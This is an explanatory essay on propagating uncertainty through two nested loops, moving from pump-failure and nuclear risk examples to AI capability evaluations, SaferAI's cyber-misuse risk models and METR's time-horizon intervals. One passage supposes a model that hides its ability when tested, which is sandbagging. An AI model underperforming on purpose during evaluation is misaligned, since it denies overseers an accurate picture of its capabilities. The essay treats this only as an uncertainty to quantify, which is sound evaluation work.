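The outer loop needs a distribution for every unknown, and sometimes only experts can supply one. Eliciting it can take care, because few experts can say how uncertain they are about a variance. In *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, Alhussain and Oakley (2017) instead have the interviewer ask about a proportion, which is more familiar. Suppose exam marks follow a bell curve with a mean of 60. An expert who is sure that between 25% and 45% of students will score from 60 to 70 has implied that the standard deviation is between 6 and 15 marks. For a pump of an entirely new design, though, an engineer may have no basis for preferring one failure rate to another within a wide range.

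The simplest alternative is to give only the range. If the pump's failure rate is between 0.02 and 0.5 per year, the chance that both pumps fail within the year is between 0.04% and 15%. The outer loop becomes a search for the lowest and highest results, and the analyst doesn't assign probabilities to the values in between.

A probability box applies the same idea to a whole distribution. For the time until a given pump fails, the two extreme rates give a lower curve and an upper curve:

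$$1-e^{-0.02t} \;\le\; P(\text{fails by } t) \;\le\; 1-e^{-0.5t}$$

The chance of failure is between 2% and 39% within one year, and between 10% and 92% within five years. The true curve may be any distribution that stays between these bounds, including one where the failure rate rises as the pump wears out. Analysts can also make such a box from an ordinary double loop by keeping only the outer edges of the family of curves. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (Osman, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes DAKOTA, a software package that can do both. The paper's demonstration on a reactor design varied one input at a time, with 200 samples each, so it did not test the nested method.

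Dempster-Shafer belief functions, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, lie between a range and a full distribution. The analyst divides a total weight of 1 among sets of values instead of single values. For any statement $A$, two sums then give a lower and an upper probability:

$$\text{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B) \qquad\qquad \text{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B)$$

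Here $m(B)$ is the weight on set $B$. The belief in $A$ is the total weight on sets that lie entirely within $A$, and the plausibility of $A$ is the total weight on sets that overlap it. Suppose the engineer puts a weight of 0.5 on rates from 0.02 to 0.1, 0.2 on rates above 0.1 up to 0.5, and the other 0.3 on the whole range, for evidence that doesn't favour either part. The belief that the rate is at most 0.1 is then 0.5, and its plausibility is 0.8. Using the best and worst rate in each set and averaging by weight puts the chance that both pumps fail between 0.2% and 8%, a narrower range than the simple interval gives.

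The standard rule for combining belief functions from several sources can give badly wrong results when the sources conflict. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to a low failure rate and 1% to a medium one, and another assigns 99% to a high rate and 1% to a medium one. The rule discards every combination on which they disagree and rescales the rest to 100%, so the combined result assigns 100% to a medium rate.

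### The Bayesian objection and the reply

Bayesians object to all these alternatives. Kaplan and Garrick regard probability as the right tool precisely when data are scarce, because it expresses a state of knowledge, which everyone has. The owner of the pumping station still has to decide whether to buy a third pump, and a range of 0.04% to 15% doesn't settle that. An owner who decides on the basis of the 15% makes the same choice as if the highest rate were certain. A range also leaves out information when the engineer thinks some rates are more likely than others. The engineer also has to justify the ends of the range, since the true rate could lie outside them.

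One objection to representing epistemic uncertainty with a probability distribution is that an unjustified distribution looks more informative than it is. Chowdhary and Dupuis (2018), in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification*, see little justification for treating most epistemic uncertainty as random. They accept the practice for roughly checking which inputs matter, but want firm bounds for critical uses such as regulation.

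Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same probabilities, but an example in Siu and colleagues' guide shows how hard this is in practice. US reactors had run for 3,839 reactor-years by the end of 2013 without a large early release of radioactive material. The guide combines this record with three starting distributions that statisticians call "non-informative". By its formulas, the estimated mean frequencies are about 2, 13 and 0.9 per 100,000 reactor-years. The highest is 14 times the lowest, entirely because of the starting distribution. Siu and colleagues warn against using such distributions for decisions when the data are this weak.

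Chowdhary and Dupuis propose a compromise. The analyst starts with a best-guess distribution $\gamma$ for the unknowns and then asks how bad the result could be under any distribution $\theta$ that is not too different from it. They measure the difference by relative entropy, $R(\theta\|\gamma)$, which is zero when the two are identical. If $F(y)$ is the failure probability that the inner loop gives for parameter value $y$, then for any positive number $c$

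$$\int F(y)\,\theta(dy) \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\log\int e^{cF(y)}\,\gamma(dy) \;+\; \frac{1}{c}R(\theta\|\gamma)$$

The analyst picks the $c$ that makes the bound tightest. With the pump table as the best guess, allowing a relative entropy of up to 0.14 lets the probability of the highest rate rise from 25% to about 50%. The bound on the probability that both pumps fail is then about 8%, compared with 4.3% for the best guess. Someone has to choose the limit of 0.14. For regulated products, Chowdhary and Dupuis suggest that the interested parties negotiate it before anyone collects data.

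Much of this disagreement disappears when there is a particular decision to make. If the owner would buy a third pump whether the chance of flooding was 0.04% or 15%, the range is enough. If the owner would decide differently at the two ends, they need either a single probability or a rule about how cautious to be, and it is better to state which one was used.

### How the predictions compare with experience

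Since the 2011 Fukushima accident, several researchers have estimated the frequency of core damage by dividing the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years. Siu and colleagues compiled these estimates, along with those from risk assessments of 61 US reactors.

| Basis of the estimate | Accidents counted | Core damage per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| All power reactors, including early experimental ones | 11 | 8 |
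| A shorter list, with Fukushima as three accidents | 6 | 4 |
| Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima as three | 4 | 2 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 2 |
| US reactors only: Three Mile Island | 1 | 3 |
| US risk assessments | None: calculated from models | 0.04 to 1, with an average of 0.5 |

The accident counts give rates 4 to 16 times the average from the US assessments. Siu and colleagues reject the comparison as a basis for regulation because a single worldwide rate treats all reactors as interchangeable, when their designs, sites and rules differ and many plants have improved after past accidents. They were defending their own agency's methods against critics, but their objection is fair, since the US assessments alone differ from one another by more than a factor of ten. The counts also depend on judgement. One tsunami caused all three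 meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are not independent evidence, but counting them as one accident hides the fact that a single event can destroy several reactors.

If every reactor had always had the current US average of 0.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about 0.8 accidents in the 15,182 reactor-years up to 2013. Six occurred, and the chance of at least that many would be about 1 in 10,000. Treating Fukushima as one accident leaves four, and the chance of at least four is a little under 1%. So the average can't have applied to all reactors throughout their history, though nobody claims that it did. For US reactors, the expected number is 0.2 and the chance of at least one accident is about 17%. The one US accident is therefore weak evidence against the US assessments, and far too little to confirm them.

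Individual components provide a better check because they fail often enough to count. NRC studies found that the failure rates in risk assessments were generally consistent with operating experience. This is unsurprising, since analysts had derived many of the rates from it. Experts' early guesses about how often accident-starting events occur were too high.

The more serious errors came from what the models left out. The Reactor Safety Study covered a major fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 only briefly, and analysts developed detailed fire models only afterwards. A French study in 1990 found that the risk while a reactor is shut down could be comparable to the risk at full power. By 1990, NRC analysts had also identified failures that were less well recognised in 1975, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps, and new ways for operators to recover from an accident. The Union of Concerned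 Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticised risk assessments for considering only damage to the reactor core, when used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard.

Kaplan and Garrick had foreseen this criticism. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list of accidents and estimating its frequency from the fact that no such accident had yet happened. The resulting estimate may be too large to be useful. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,839 reactor-years without an accident from an unlisted cause would put the 95% upper bound at about 8 per 10,000 reactor-years. That is 16 times the average frequency that the US assessments calculate for all listed causes combined. A lower estimate for "other" would require a judgement about how thoroughly people have searched for unlisted causes.

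There is also good evidence that experts make their ranges too narrow. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared past measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more accurate values. The published error bars consistently understated the actual errors, even though careful physicists were measuring quantities that don't change. Part of each error bar was a judgement about possible systematic errors, and the paper noted that psychologists had found similar overconfidence when people estimate probabilities. The experts who supply distributions for an outer loop make the same kind of judgement, usually with less data and often with no prospect of a later measurement to correct them.

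### What the nesting can guarantee

The two loops separate what the analyst enters as chance from what they enter as ignorance. Chance appears within each curve and ignorance as the spread between curves, so a reader can see which dominates. An unknown that several components share correctly affects them all at once.

The loops can't correct errors in the engineer's inputs. Suppose the pumps' true failure rate is 1 per year, twice the highest rate the engineer considered. The chance that both fail within the year is then 40%, but the highest curve in the family gives 15%. Running more simulations would make each curve smoother without moving any of them towards 40%. If a fire the engineer never listed could also disable both pumps, neither loop would simulate it.

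## Applying nested propagation to an AI safety evaluation

An evaluator can apply nested propagation to an AI test much as an engineer applies it to the two pumps. The inner loop covers run-to-run randomness, and the outer loop covers sampling error, elicitation and behaviour outside the test. The illustrative example below takes its score from the 100-task test, but its other inputs are assumed rather than measured on a real model.

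### A worked example

The model succeeded on 20 of 100 independent tasks. This time, the developer has promised extra safeguards if a well-equipped user could get the model to succeed on more than 50% of such tasks in real use.

The sources of uncertainty are easiest to add on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a success rate *p* is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50% and negative below it. Adding a gain to a percentage could take it past 100%, but every log-odds value converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. A score of 20% has a log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.386, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}$, or 0.25.

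The log-odds of success in real use is then a sum of three terms:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}} = s + g + d$$

Here *s* is the log-odds of success in the test set-up, *g* is the gain from better elicitation, and *d* is the shift between the test and real use. The evaluator gives each a normal distribution.

| Term | Mean | Standard deviation | What it means for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
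| Test result *s* | −1.386 | 0.25 | On its own, a 95% interval of 13% to 29% |
| Elicitation gain *g* | 0.8 | 0.5 | The mean gain raises 20% to 36% |
| Generalisation shift *d* | 0 | 0.6 | One standard deviation turns 36% into 23% or 50% |

Each pass of the outer loop draws one value of each term and adds them. No simulation is necessary here, because a sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is −1.386 + 0.8, or −0.586, and its standard deviation is

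$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.82$$

Converted back to a success rate, the median is 36% and the 95% interval is 10% to 74%. The chance that the rate exceeds 50% is about 24%, and the chance that it exceeds the 30% threshold from the earlier examples is about 62%. The usual interval of 13% to 29% includes only the first term, which accounts for 9% of the total variance. Elicitation accounts for 37% and generalisation for 54%.

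The normal distribution for the gain is slightly wrong because it allows a 5% chance that the best available methods do worse than the evaluator's. Cutting off the negative values raises the chance of exceeding the threshold only from 24% to 25%. The choice of mean and spread matters much more.

### Chance within each outer draw

The inner loop holds the success rate fixed and simulates outcomes. For example, an attacker might make five independent attempts at a task on which the model succeeds at its average rate.

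| Draw from the outer loop | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 10% | 41% |
| Median | 36% | 89% |
| High end of the interval | 74% | 99.9% |

So an attacker who can retry will probably succeed at such a task even if the true rate is at the median, well below the threshold. The differences between rows reflect epistemic uncertainty, while the chance in each row reflects aleatory uncertainty.

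The table would overstate the danger if tasks differed a lot in difficulty, because retries don't help on tasks the model never solves. For an attacker who picks a task at random, the true figure for the median row is between 36% and 89%. The evaluator would need to run each task repeatedly to narrow that range.

### What further evidence would change

The developer might want to know whether to spend money on more tasks, better elicitation or a better match between the test and real use. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes a suitable way to compare these options. The analyst first averages over the random inputs, such as the height of the next flood at a levee, and then estimates how much each unknown, such as the levee's strength, contributes to the remaining uncertainty.

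Using 400 tasks instead of 100, with the same 20% score, lowers the chance of exceeding the threshold only from 24% to 23%, and an unlimited number of tasks would leave it at 23%. Halving the spread of the elicitation gain lowers the chance to 20%, and halving the spread of the generalisation shift lowers it to 18%. Halving both would lower it to about 10%.

These figures assume that new evidence leaves the best estimate unchanged, but it usually shifts the estimate. A team that studies elicitation more closely may learn that the gain is larger than 0.8. The chance of exceeding the threshold still averages 24% across everything the team might find, because a developer who expected it to fall should already have lowered it. Evidence helps by moving the chance closer to 0% or 100%, which makes a wrong decision less likely.

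The table shows the effect of a typical movement (one standard deviation either way). To compare the benefits, suppose using the extra safeguards means a loss of 1 unit, and going without them means a loss of 4 units if the true rate is above 50%. On current evidence, going without them has a slightly lower expected loss, at 0.95 units. The last column shows how much of that loss the developer would avoid on average by gathering the evidence before deciding.

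| Evidence gathered | Chance of exceeding 50% if the estimate stays put | If the estimate moves down or up | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks instead of 100 | 23% | 16% or 32% | 0.11 |
| Enough to halve the elicitation spread | 20% | 7% or 41% | 0.25 |
| Enough to halve the generalisation spread | 18% | 4% or 46% | 0.31 |

Learning the true rate exactly would avoid a loss of 0.71. In this example, 300 new tasks are worth less than half as much as a good study of elicitation, and they may well cost more. The ranking depends on the assumed spreads. If the original test had only ten tasks, sampling error would be the largest source of uncertainty, and adding tasks would be the obvious choice.

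### Ranges in place of distributions

An evaluator who can't justify a normal distribution for the gain or the shift can use ranges instead. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests expressing epistemic uncertainty this way, for example as a 25% to 50% chance that a model gives inaccurate information. It adds that evaluators should describe the knowledge behind such a range and how strong that knowledge is.

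Suppose the gain is between 0 and 1.5, the shift is between −1 and 1, and the score is fixed at 20%. The lowest possible log-odds is −1.386 + 0 − 1, or −2.386, and the highest is −1.386 + 1.5 + 1, or 1.114. The success rate in real use is then between 8% and 75%. Replacing the fixed score with the ends of its 95% interval, to account for sampling error, would widen this range to between 5% and 83%.

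The range is about as wide as the interval from the distributions, but it doesn't yield a 24% chance or any other probability of exceeding the threshold. It does show what the developer would have to prove to rule out exceeding it. The rate exceeds 50% only if the gain and the shift add up to more than 1.386. If a shift of 1 is possible, the developer must show that the gain is below 0.386, meaning that better elicitation could not have raised the test score above about 27%.

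### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Some researchers already put experts' uncertainty through calculations of this kind. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), quantitative risk modelling for AI is still emerging, and cyberattacks are among its most developed areas. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The work comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. In each scenario, the expected annual loss is

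$$L = N \times A \times \prod_i p_i \times D$$

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p_i$ is the chance of completing step *i* given success at the previous steps, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack.

Experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five cybersecurity experts.

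A computer then drew values from the fitted distributions, using only one expert's estimates in each draw. This kept each expert's estimates together, just as both pumps must have the same failure rate within each draw.

A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explains that the cyber model's simulation has only the outer loop, over the parameters, and that all its randomness represents epistemic uncertainty. For each draw, the simulation calculates the expected loss directly instead of simulating attacks. The paper lists a two-loop version as a possible extension, which the team omitted to keep the first version simple. The spread in the model's results therefore reflects uncertainty about the parameters but leaves out the variation in losses from year to year.

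That omission limits the claims the model can support. Suppose everybody knew that a certain attack succeeds once every ten years on average and does $1 billion of damage. The model would give an annual loss of $100 million with no uncertainty. But about 90% of years would have no loss, and the rest would have a loss of at least $1 billion. The methodology paper aims to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", which require the inner loop. The cyber report acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer such a probability to an expected loss. It also warns that damage per attack probably has a long upper tail, which experts find hard to judge when estimating an average.

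AI systems at the level of late 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought these AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from how the experts expressed uncertainty. Their ranges for attacks with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without it. A long upper tail raises an average, so shortening it lowers the expected loss even when the best guess stays the same. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

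GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts about outcomes more directly. When they assumed that AI systems capable of helping to build such worms were widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. The cyber model has no comparable figure for the chance of a very large attack. But a single probability from an expert already combines randomness and ignorance, so a reader can't tell how much further evidence might change it.

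### Whether the method transfers to AI

AI calculations rest more on judgement than those in nuclear engineering. Pumps fail often enough for engineers to check many of the failure rates they assume, but evaluators have few measurements of elicitation gains and even fewer of generalisation shifts. In the worked example, reasonable evaluators could assume a mean elicitation gain of 0.4 or 1.2 instead of 0.8, which would change the chance of exceeding the threshold from 24% to 11% or 41%, respectively.

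The cyber study gives some idea of how good such judgements are. Experts should generally have given wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The published ranges for the other eight scenarios don't include this difference, because no human panel estimated the effects of AI in them.

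The team also tested a reviewer by falsifying three of 12 probabilities, after warning that some might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, though sometimes mildly. For one step, the team had replaced its estimate of 50% with 85%, and the reviewer called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. Expert review can evidently catch large errors, but the test doesn't show that the original estimates were accurate.

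Judgement is an even larger part of models of biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts must reason about attacks that have never happened. Nuclear analysts also relied on expert panels for questions they couldn't answer from data, but models of biological attacks depend on judgement much more.

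Errors may also be shared across models and tests. Suppose a developer tests three models with the same harness, and each has a 24% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one model exceeds it would be about 56%. If one unknown flaw in the harness caused all the uncertainty, that chance would still be 24%, but all three models would exceed the threshold if any did. The methodology paper describes under-elicitation as a shared cause of error. Its estimates assume that the benchmark scores are accurate, and it states that an explicit term for under-elicitation would probably outweigh every other parameter.

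The two loops can handle a shared error if the analyst draws it once and applies it to every model. Weaker links are harder to represent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, which join separate distributions and control how strongly they move together, but someone must still estimate that strength. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between the gain and the shift would raise the chance of exceeding the threshold to 28%, while a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 17%.

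AI systems also change much faster than reactors, so an elicitation gain measured on last year's models may be wrong for this year's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the field's lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of change. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that new evidence updates them all. It warns that such a network goes out of date unless people keep adding evidence and reviewing both its structure and its numbers. The cyber model partly accounts for progress by estimating losses for an AI system that can solve every task in its two benchmarks, but it has no estimates beyond that level.

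Unlike a pump, an AI model may perform differently when it is being tested, and a normal distribution centred on zero describes that possibility poorly. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is hiding its ability and would really succeed 90% of the time. Adding this to the worked example raises the chance of exceeding the threshold only from 24% to 28%, but it raises the upper end of the 95% interval from 74% to 90%.

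Some critics doubt that analysts can list what might go wrong. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify how a system might fail, but that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI because it works in open-ended environments. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further in *Dark Speculation*, writing that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the set of possible outcomes is unclear. Even so, they propose that one group keep inventing detailed catastrophe scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each.

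This objection is stronger against estimates of total risk than against the worked example, which concerns the success rate on a defined type of task. A similar dispute arose in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's blog post about the cyber model. A critic argued that experts may agree on narrow questions only because their real disagreement is about how to combine the answers, which the organisers settled by choosing the model. For example, attackers in the model don't make more attempts when attacks become more profitable, and defenders don't spend more when losses grow. The critic would rather ask experts to estimate the total risk directly.

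SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may imagine different scenarios when asked a broad one. It conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel out this advantage, and it hopes to use both methods and compare the results. That seems best, because if the direct and calculated estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one is badly wrong, and using only one method would not have revealed the error.

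These objections don't justify going back to the usual error bar, because leaving a term out of the calculation sets it to zero. An evaluator who uses the interval of 13% to 29% to judge real use assumes with certainty that better elicitation would add nothing and that the test matches real use perfectly. On those assumptions, the chance that the true rate exceeds 50% is less than one in ten million. Few people who have read about elicitation would accept those odds. An evaluator who is unsure whether the mean gain is 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 can publish the chance for each, and even the lowest is 11%.

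The argument doesn't apply to an evaluator who claims only to have measured performance on tasks of this type in this set-up, because the omitted terms aren't part of that estimand. It also doesn't show that any particular distribution is right, and a developer with an incentive to release a model could choose one with a small spread. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends recording every modelling choice and regularly checking forecasts against outcomes. In the worked example, an evaluator could publish the assumed gain of 0.8 before another team tries to elicit more from the same model, then compare it with the gain that team achieves.

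SaferAI also appeals to the history of nuclear regulation. Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the official position was that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, which in effect treated the risk as zero. The regulator withdrew its support for some of the study's findings in 1979. But the study had found that much of the risk came from apparently minor events, not the catastrophic failures that regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events.

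## What METR's time-horizon intervals include and omit

METR publishes its time-horizon estimates with 95% intervals and releases data and code, so outsiders can check which uncertainties the intervals include. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI agent works on a task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

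### The curve and the bootstrap

In January 2026 METR released a larger version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, somebody estimated the time. Each model typically attempts each task six to eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a human time *t*, the predicted success rate is

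$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the success probability falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is usually much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by resampling the old:

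1. Draw task families at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the curve to the resampled results and record the horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the interval.

| Level of resampling | Uncertainty it represents | What would reduce it |
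|---|---|---|
| Families | Which kinds of task the suite happens to contain | More families |
| Tasks | Which tasks happen to represent each kind | More tasks per family |
| Attempts | Luck in the runs that METR observed | More attempts per task |

All of this is sampling error, and the published interval pools it into one range, so a reader can't tell how much a horizon would change if METR only reran the same tasks. When METR compared two software systems for running the tests, it noted that its intervals overstate the variation from rerunning because they also include the choice of families and tasks.

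Resampling the attempts probably adds the least to the width of METR's intervals. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task had all succeeded or all failed. Resampling six successes always gives six successes, so only the other 17% of cases can add spread when attempts are resampled. Six attempts can miss occasional failures, so the resampling slightly understates run-to-run randomness.

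Run-to-run randomness also affects the curve, and more attempts would not remove it there. In a two-loop calculation, each resample would be one draw of the outer loop, and its curve would supply the success probabilities for the inner loop. Those probabilities would apply to a randomly chosen task of a given length, not to repeated attempts at one task. GPT-5's results showed that a success rate near 50% can come largely from a mix of tasks that a model always solves and tasks that it never solves.

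### Changes to the analysis

Every refit in the bootstrap uses the same formula, human times and harness, so an error in any of them can move the whole interval without widening it. In March 2026, METR found such an error: its software had included regularisation, a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallower curve through its results on those tasks falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

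METR then published a note testing other reasonable analysis choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest time horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives that horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
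| Leaving out public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | Opus 4.6 falls to about 7 hours 38 minutes |

The choice of curve matters because the logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail those tasks, and the fit has to flatten the whole curve to accommodate a few such failures. METR demonstrated the problem by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. (The 80% horizon nearly doubled.)

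METR compared the curves by how well they predicted results on families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. METR's figures imply that this curve puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, nearly a third below the published figure. The curve's better predictions are a good statistical argument for the lower figure.

The public tasks make up about 15% of the suite, and removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell much more, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks, on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The interval already accounts for this sensitivity, because some resamples leave out RE-Bench tasks by chance.

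METR's intervals do not account for noise in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest probably rank there partly because someone overestimated their length, which would inflate the time horizons of the strongest models.

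METR estimated the size of this effect by adding noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With the kind of curve METR currently fits, this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by an average of 25% to 40%. The extrapolation is fragile, because in simulations that added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase.

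METR concluded that reasonable alternative analyses generally give estimates inside the published intervals, so each change is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The intervals still don't account for these changes, because an analyst who adopted one would get a new estimate with its own wide interval.

An independent error that is equally likely to raise or lower the result would widen the interval only slightly. For example, if an interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, adding an error with a 95% range of a factor of 1.5 each way would widen it to a factor of about 2.2 each way. But most of the changes METR tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so they would shift the interval downwards, and their effects can add up. When METR adjusted for noise and used only private tasks, three of the logistic and survival curves gave Opus 4.6 a horizon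 between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes, right at the lower end of its published interval.

### Errors in human times, and the trend

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside analysis from November 2026 (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in the time humans take on each task through to the models' horizons and the doubling time. This widened the horizon intervals by 14%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

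The two results differ so much because independent errors on many tasks partly cancel, while a shared error affects every task in the same way. If the people METR hired were all slower than the experts it wants to represent, timing more people like them would not reveal the error. METR says on its page that its times are probably too long in one respect, because the people it timed had much less context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs.

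METR ignores failed human attempts when estimating how long tasks take, which may make its horizons too low. Somebody who gives up after six hours has provided some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that considering failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original study, explained in a January 2026 METR note that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. That is a sensible reason not to count every failure in full, but it leaves open how many to count. Adjusting for failures raises the horizons of the strongest models and adjusting for noise lowers them, so neither adjustment settles whether the published figures are too high or too low.

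The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Suppose that the best models' horizon doubles every *d* days, so that a model released on day *D* has a horizon *h* with $\log_2 h = a + D/d$. If every human time should be multiplied by some factor *c*, then

$$\log_2(c\,h) = (a+\log_2 c) + \frac{D}{d}$$

The error changes the starting level, *a*, but not *d*. On METR's log-scale graph, it moves every point up or down by the same distance, so the slope of the line stays the same.

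An error that grows with task length does change the slope, though often not by much. The tasks in the original study spanned a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the true span would be 12 doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer.

The same error affects recent trends more because they cover a smaller range of horizons. In Time Horizon 1.1, horizons rise from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. A twofold error at the top of this range would make the doubling time about 18% longer. Such an error is plausible because METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a consistent error in the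 long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

ErnestScribbler identified another possible bias but lacked the data to test it. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and progress has been faster than the graph shows.

The mix of tasks can also change the trend. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The trend is therefore less robust to changes that raise some models' estimates and lower others' than to an error that all models share.

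### Where longer tasks are not harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with a spline, which is a flexible curve, and with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Their preferred model gives every task its own difficulty, which depends partly on its human time and partly on its family, and allows attempts at the same task to be correlated. METR's formula with a shared slope, which treats all attempts as independent, predicted that the attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of sets. The actual figure was 83%.

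They found that difficulty rises steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both jumps are tenfold. In the flat region, a small change in a model's success rates greatly changes its 50% time horizon.

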